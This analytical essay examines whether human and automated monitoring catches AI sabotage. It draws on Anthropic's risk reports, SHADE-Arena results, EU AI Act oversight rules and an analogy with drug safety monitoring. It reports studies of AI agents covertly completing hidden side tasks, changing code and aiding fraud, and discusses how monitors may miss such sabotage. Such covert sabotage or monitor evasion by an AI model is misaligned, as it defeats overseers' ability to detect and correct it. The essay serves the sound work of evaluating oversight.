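A test of the model alone can still lead to a conclusion that depends on how people behave. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Anthropic reports in its *Risk Report* of February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. No users take part, so the score shouldn't change as people get used to the model. But Anthropic infers that a model with similar abilities and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That inference holds only where monitoring is as close as in the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that real deployments don't always have such consistent monitoring.

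Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations from 2026 in which AI agents covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Simulations like these show what agents may do, but not whether a colleague in a real office would notice.

Trials in which people use a model measure user behavior directly, but they are often too short to show the effects of long use. For example, the 2026 experiment with a misleading video assistant lasted about 20 minutes.

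When a product includes human approval, the test result depends heavily on who does the approving. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The paid testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment probably felt less conflict between the two.

Monitoring after release covers real work, but often only part of it. In a pilot in April and May 2026, Anthropic analyzed Claude conversations for outside researchers. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 chats, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. METR's sample came from before and after a model release, so METR could compare the two periods. All the conversations came from individual plans, so the pilot provides little evidence of how people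 supervise Claude on accounts their employers provide. Researchers also can't observe how habits develop over years in a window of two months at most.

### Applying external validity to a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating how far a trial's result generalizes. Researchers fill in the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with a confidence interval, the comparison and the study period, then state what would need more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template often goes beyond the study's evidence.

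The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening fits well. Leaving out the confidence interval, its main result would read:

*Among women attending breast screening in Sweden and enrolled over 20 months, assignment to AI-supported reading raised the share of cancers caught from 73.8% to 80.5%, compared with reading by two radiologists. Generalizing to radiologists who have used the software for many years requires additional evidence.*

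The guidelines ask researchers to define the target population and describe participants' expertise and experience with AI. This trial involved two populations, the women and the radiologists. It included more than 100,000 women, enough to estimate the effect on cancer detection fairly precisely. But the radiologists' reading habits may change, and enrolling another 100,000 women over the same months would reveal little about that.

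The comparison was with two radiologists reading each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so adding AI there would change a different process.

The guidelines recommend keeping the model version fixed during a trial so that researchers don't mistake the effect of an update for the effect of AI access. The result is easier to interpret, but it applies most directly to a version that hospitals may soon replace.

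The guidelines also recommend planning for learning over time and reporting harms such as loss of skill, complacency and over-reliance. Researchers could test whether the Swedish result holds in mature use by retesting the same radiologists years later on mammograms with known outcomes.

The template also helps with figures quoted without their context. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't show whether they made more or fewer errors than they would have without AI. For example, if they had made 100 errors without AI and 60 with it, automation bias would account for about 27 of the 60, but they would still have made 40 fewer errors with AI.

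### Where Anthropic counts on people noticing

Anthropic's February report describes several ways staff might notice sabotage by Claude. Employees report surprising behavior through the app and internal chat channels, researchers see what Claude does as they work with it, and people review all code before it enters shared codebases. Automated monitoring also covers at least 10% of prompts from most employees who use Claude Code. For outside customers, the only monitoring aimed at sabotage relied on voluntary reports from users and researchers. Anthropic provides an email address for safety issues, but users have to notice a problem before they can report it.

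The report's main discussion of these safeguards doesn't state what share of problems staff catch or how long they had been using Claude. Anthropic says it put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable human reports are, and it isn't confident that staff would report every important kind of problem. It had tested parts of its automated monitoring, but not the whole process.

Anthropic argues that a low catch rate may be enough against targeted sabotage of safety research. Once staff catch one attempt, they can search for the others and undo most of the damage. If each attempt has a chance *d* of being caught, independently of the rest, then over *n* attempts:

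**chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ**

| Catch rate | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |

This is reassuring about a model that misbehaves often. But Anthropic describes targeted sabotage as needing few actions, and the catch rate matters a great deal when there are few attempts. The attempts may also be alike, so a reviewer who misses one is likely to miss the next. A researcher who fixes a strange bug without suspecting sabotage won't look for other attempts.

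In February, Anthropic's staff did not commonly leave any critical part of its research to Claude without frequent human participation and review. The company expects this safeguard to weaken as it develops agents that automate safety research. This is an unusually clear statement that an assumption about human checking is temporary, although the passage gives no date for retesting the assumption.

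Anthropic does revisit its overall assessment. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In August 2026 it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded automated monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

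Developers sometimes rely on staff opinion when a model scores too well for tests to be informative. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that they no longer helped rule out dangerous autonomy. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of all staff disagreeing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

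Outside reviewers also use early deployment evidence. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without major incidents.

How much those quiet weeks should reassure anyone depends on whether people would have noticed a problem. Let *r* be the chance that a dangerous model would by then have caused an incident that somebody noticed and reported. If a safe model would cause none, then a period without reports multiplies the odds that the model is safe by:

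**1 / (1 − r)**

The odds double if *r* is 50% but rise by only about 11% if *r* is 10%. If users check less once the product is routine, *r* could fall, and the same number of quiet weeks would then be weaker evidence. This matters less for disasters that would become public even if users were inattentive.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before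 anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The law requires that a person be able to override the system, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls a capability standard. On that reading, a system could comply even if its reviewers had stopped reading and approved everything.

The duty on automation bias also falls on providers, who control only some of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that providers control the interface and instructions, while the organizations using the system control workload and working conditions. They warn that providers may treat the duty as only requiring a notice, and argue that it should be read as requiring measures that work. A notice alone would probably do little, since telling people to be careful has had little effect in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk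 that warnings will make people overcorrect and reject sound advice.

Regulators will find it hard to test whether human oversight of AI works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle the oversight requirement. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a checklist for AI used in hiring, with questions about how often monitoring takes place and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could answer both without knowing how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harms rarer and less severe.

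Article 72 of the EU AI Act offers a better legal basis for measuring human oversight again after deployment. Its current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether the system still complies. Compliance includes Article 14's requirements for human oversight, so a provider arguably has to find out whether people can still oversee the system in its third year. But Article 72 mentions the system's performance and not its reviewers' performance, and much of the relevant data belongs to the organizations using the system.

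The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 but not Article 72:

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | August 2, 2026 |
| Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans | Due by September 2, 2027 (the template was originally due by February 2, 2026) |
| Article 14, for listed uses in areas such as education and asylum | December 2, 2027 |
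| Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Providers therefore have a formal duty to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The duty will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

The law also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A change in how people use them doesn't end the exemption. If a company started selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changed its design, the tool would stay exempt from Article 14 even if recruiters gradually stopped checking its recommendations.

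### What monitoring of medicines detects and misses

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because trials before approval are too small and short to reveal every side effect. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among ten million patients, that would mean about 10,000 cases.

After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects, and regulators look for combinations of drug and illness that appear more often than expected. This works best for rare, distinctive harms that follow soon after a dose, such as liver failure in a healthy young person.

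Harms that resemble common illnesses are harder to detect. The painkiller rofecoxib had been on sale for about five years when its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a randomized trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so when a patient had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

AI errors vary in how likely people are to notice and report them. An opposing lawyer may discover that a legal brief cites a nonexistent court case and complain. But when a hiring tool ranks qualified applicants slightly too low, each of them receives an ordinary rejection and sees no error to report.

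Reports also can't show how often a side effect occurs, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Doctors tend to report more about new drugs than familiar ones, so a fall in reports may mean only that the drug is no longer new. Counts of AI misuse also miss undetected cases. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures give some idea of how often it banned people wrongly, but not of how much misuse it missed.

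Drug regulators have ways to fill some of these gaps. They can require further studies, and researchers can compare the health records of people who did and didn't take a drug. Hospitals keep those records whether or not anyone suspects the drug of causing harm. AI errors often have no comparable record, so someone has to create one, for example by having experts recheck a random sample of outputs.

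A drug's ingredients also stay the same, so evidence about it can accumulate for decades, whereas an AI product may get a new model within months.

### Do automated checks, better models or faster releases solve the problem?

Automated checks can replace tired reviewers, and the automated check in Claude Code did not get worse during long sessions, but someone still has to notice if a check stops running.

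The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any of the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging. Even a tired reviewer might have caught something in the logs, but reviewers received no record of what the filters would have flagged.

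People also have to check the automated monitors. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and found few important problems that the AI graders had missed. A company can test and train a small group of specialists more easily than all its customers, but the specialists' attention may fade too.

Better models need less checking for ordinary mistakes, as long as use doesn't grow faster than the error rate falls. Users who check less depend on someone measuring that rate on work like their own. But better models can need more checking for deliberate sabotage. Anthropic counted Opus 4.6's occasional blunders, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, as indirect evidence that it wasn't reliable enough to hide its goals. A model that made no such mistakes would be more useful, but Anthropic would lose that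 evidence and need stronger checks.

If skills fade with disuse, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, a company should keep testing the people it expects to step in. But they don't need to check everything if the remaining errors are easy to fix.

Frequent model releases make some long studies obsolete. A five-year trial of one chatbot version would mostly describe a product no longer sold. But people may carry their habits from one version to the next, so researchers can follow the same people and repeat the same test after each release. They then depend on developers for access to old versions and usage data.

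Frequent releases also give each model a shorter record of real use. If a company replaces its model every three months, reviewers never have more than three months of experience with the current one. The short record matters more when testing before release misses problems. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still difficult to reliably identify the most concerning behavior before release, and says it will regularly publish more of what it learns about how its models behave.

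### Judging one claim

Anthropic writes in its February report that informal monitoring by users is likely to be especially effective against targeted sabotage of safety research, because Claude's most important work there usually involves researchers who interact with it and can see what it does.

The claim was plausible at the time because these users are experts who know that AI systems can misbehave and care whether their experiments are right. But researchers can see an action without recognizing what is wrong with it, and the report doesn't include data on how often they catch problems, or on whether they watch as closely after a year as they did in their first week. Conditions are also changing, since Anthropic has newer models and expects agents to do more safety research on their own.

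Anthropic should measure again how often researchers catch tampering. It could insert harmless tampering into 50 experiments, each run by a different researcher, and remove it before anyone used the results. The company would first have to decide what catch rate its safety argument requires. If the argument requires a rate above 10%, researchers should catch at least 10 of the 50 cases, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 10%. Anthropic should record each researcher's tenure and repeat the test when it introduces a major new model or lets agents run experiments without a person watching.

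A poor result wouldn't by itself overturn Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk, because the company also relied on evidence that the model was unlikely to have hidden goals and not capable enough to pursue them unnoticed. But if researchers caught only two or three of the 50, Anthropic should stop counting on them to notice sabotage.
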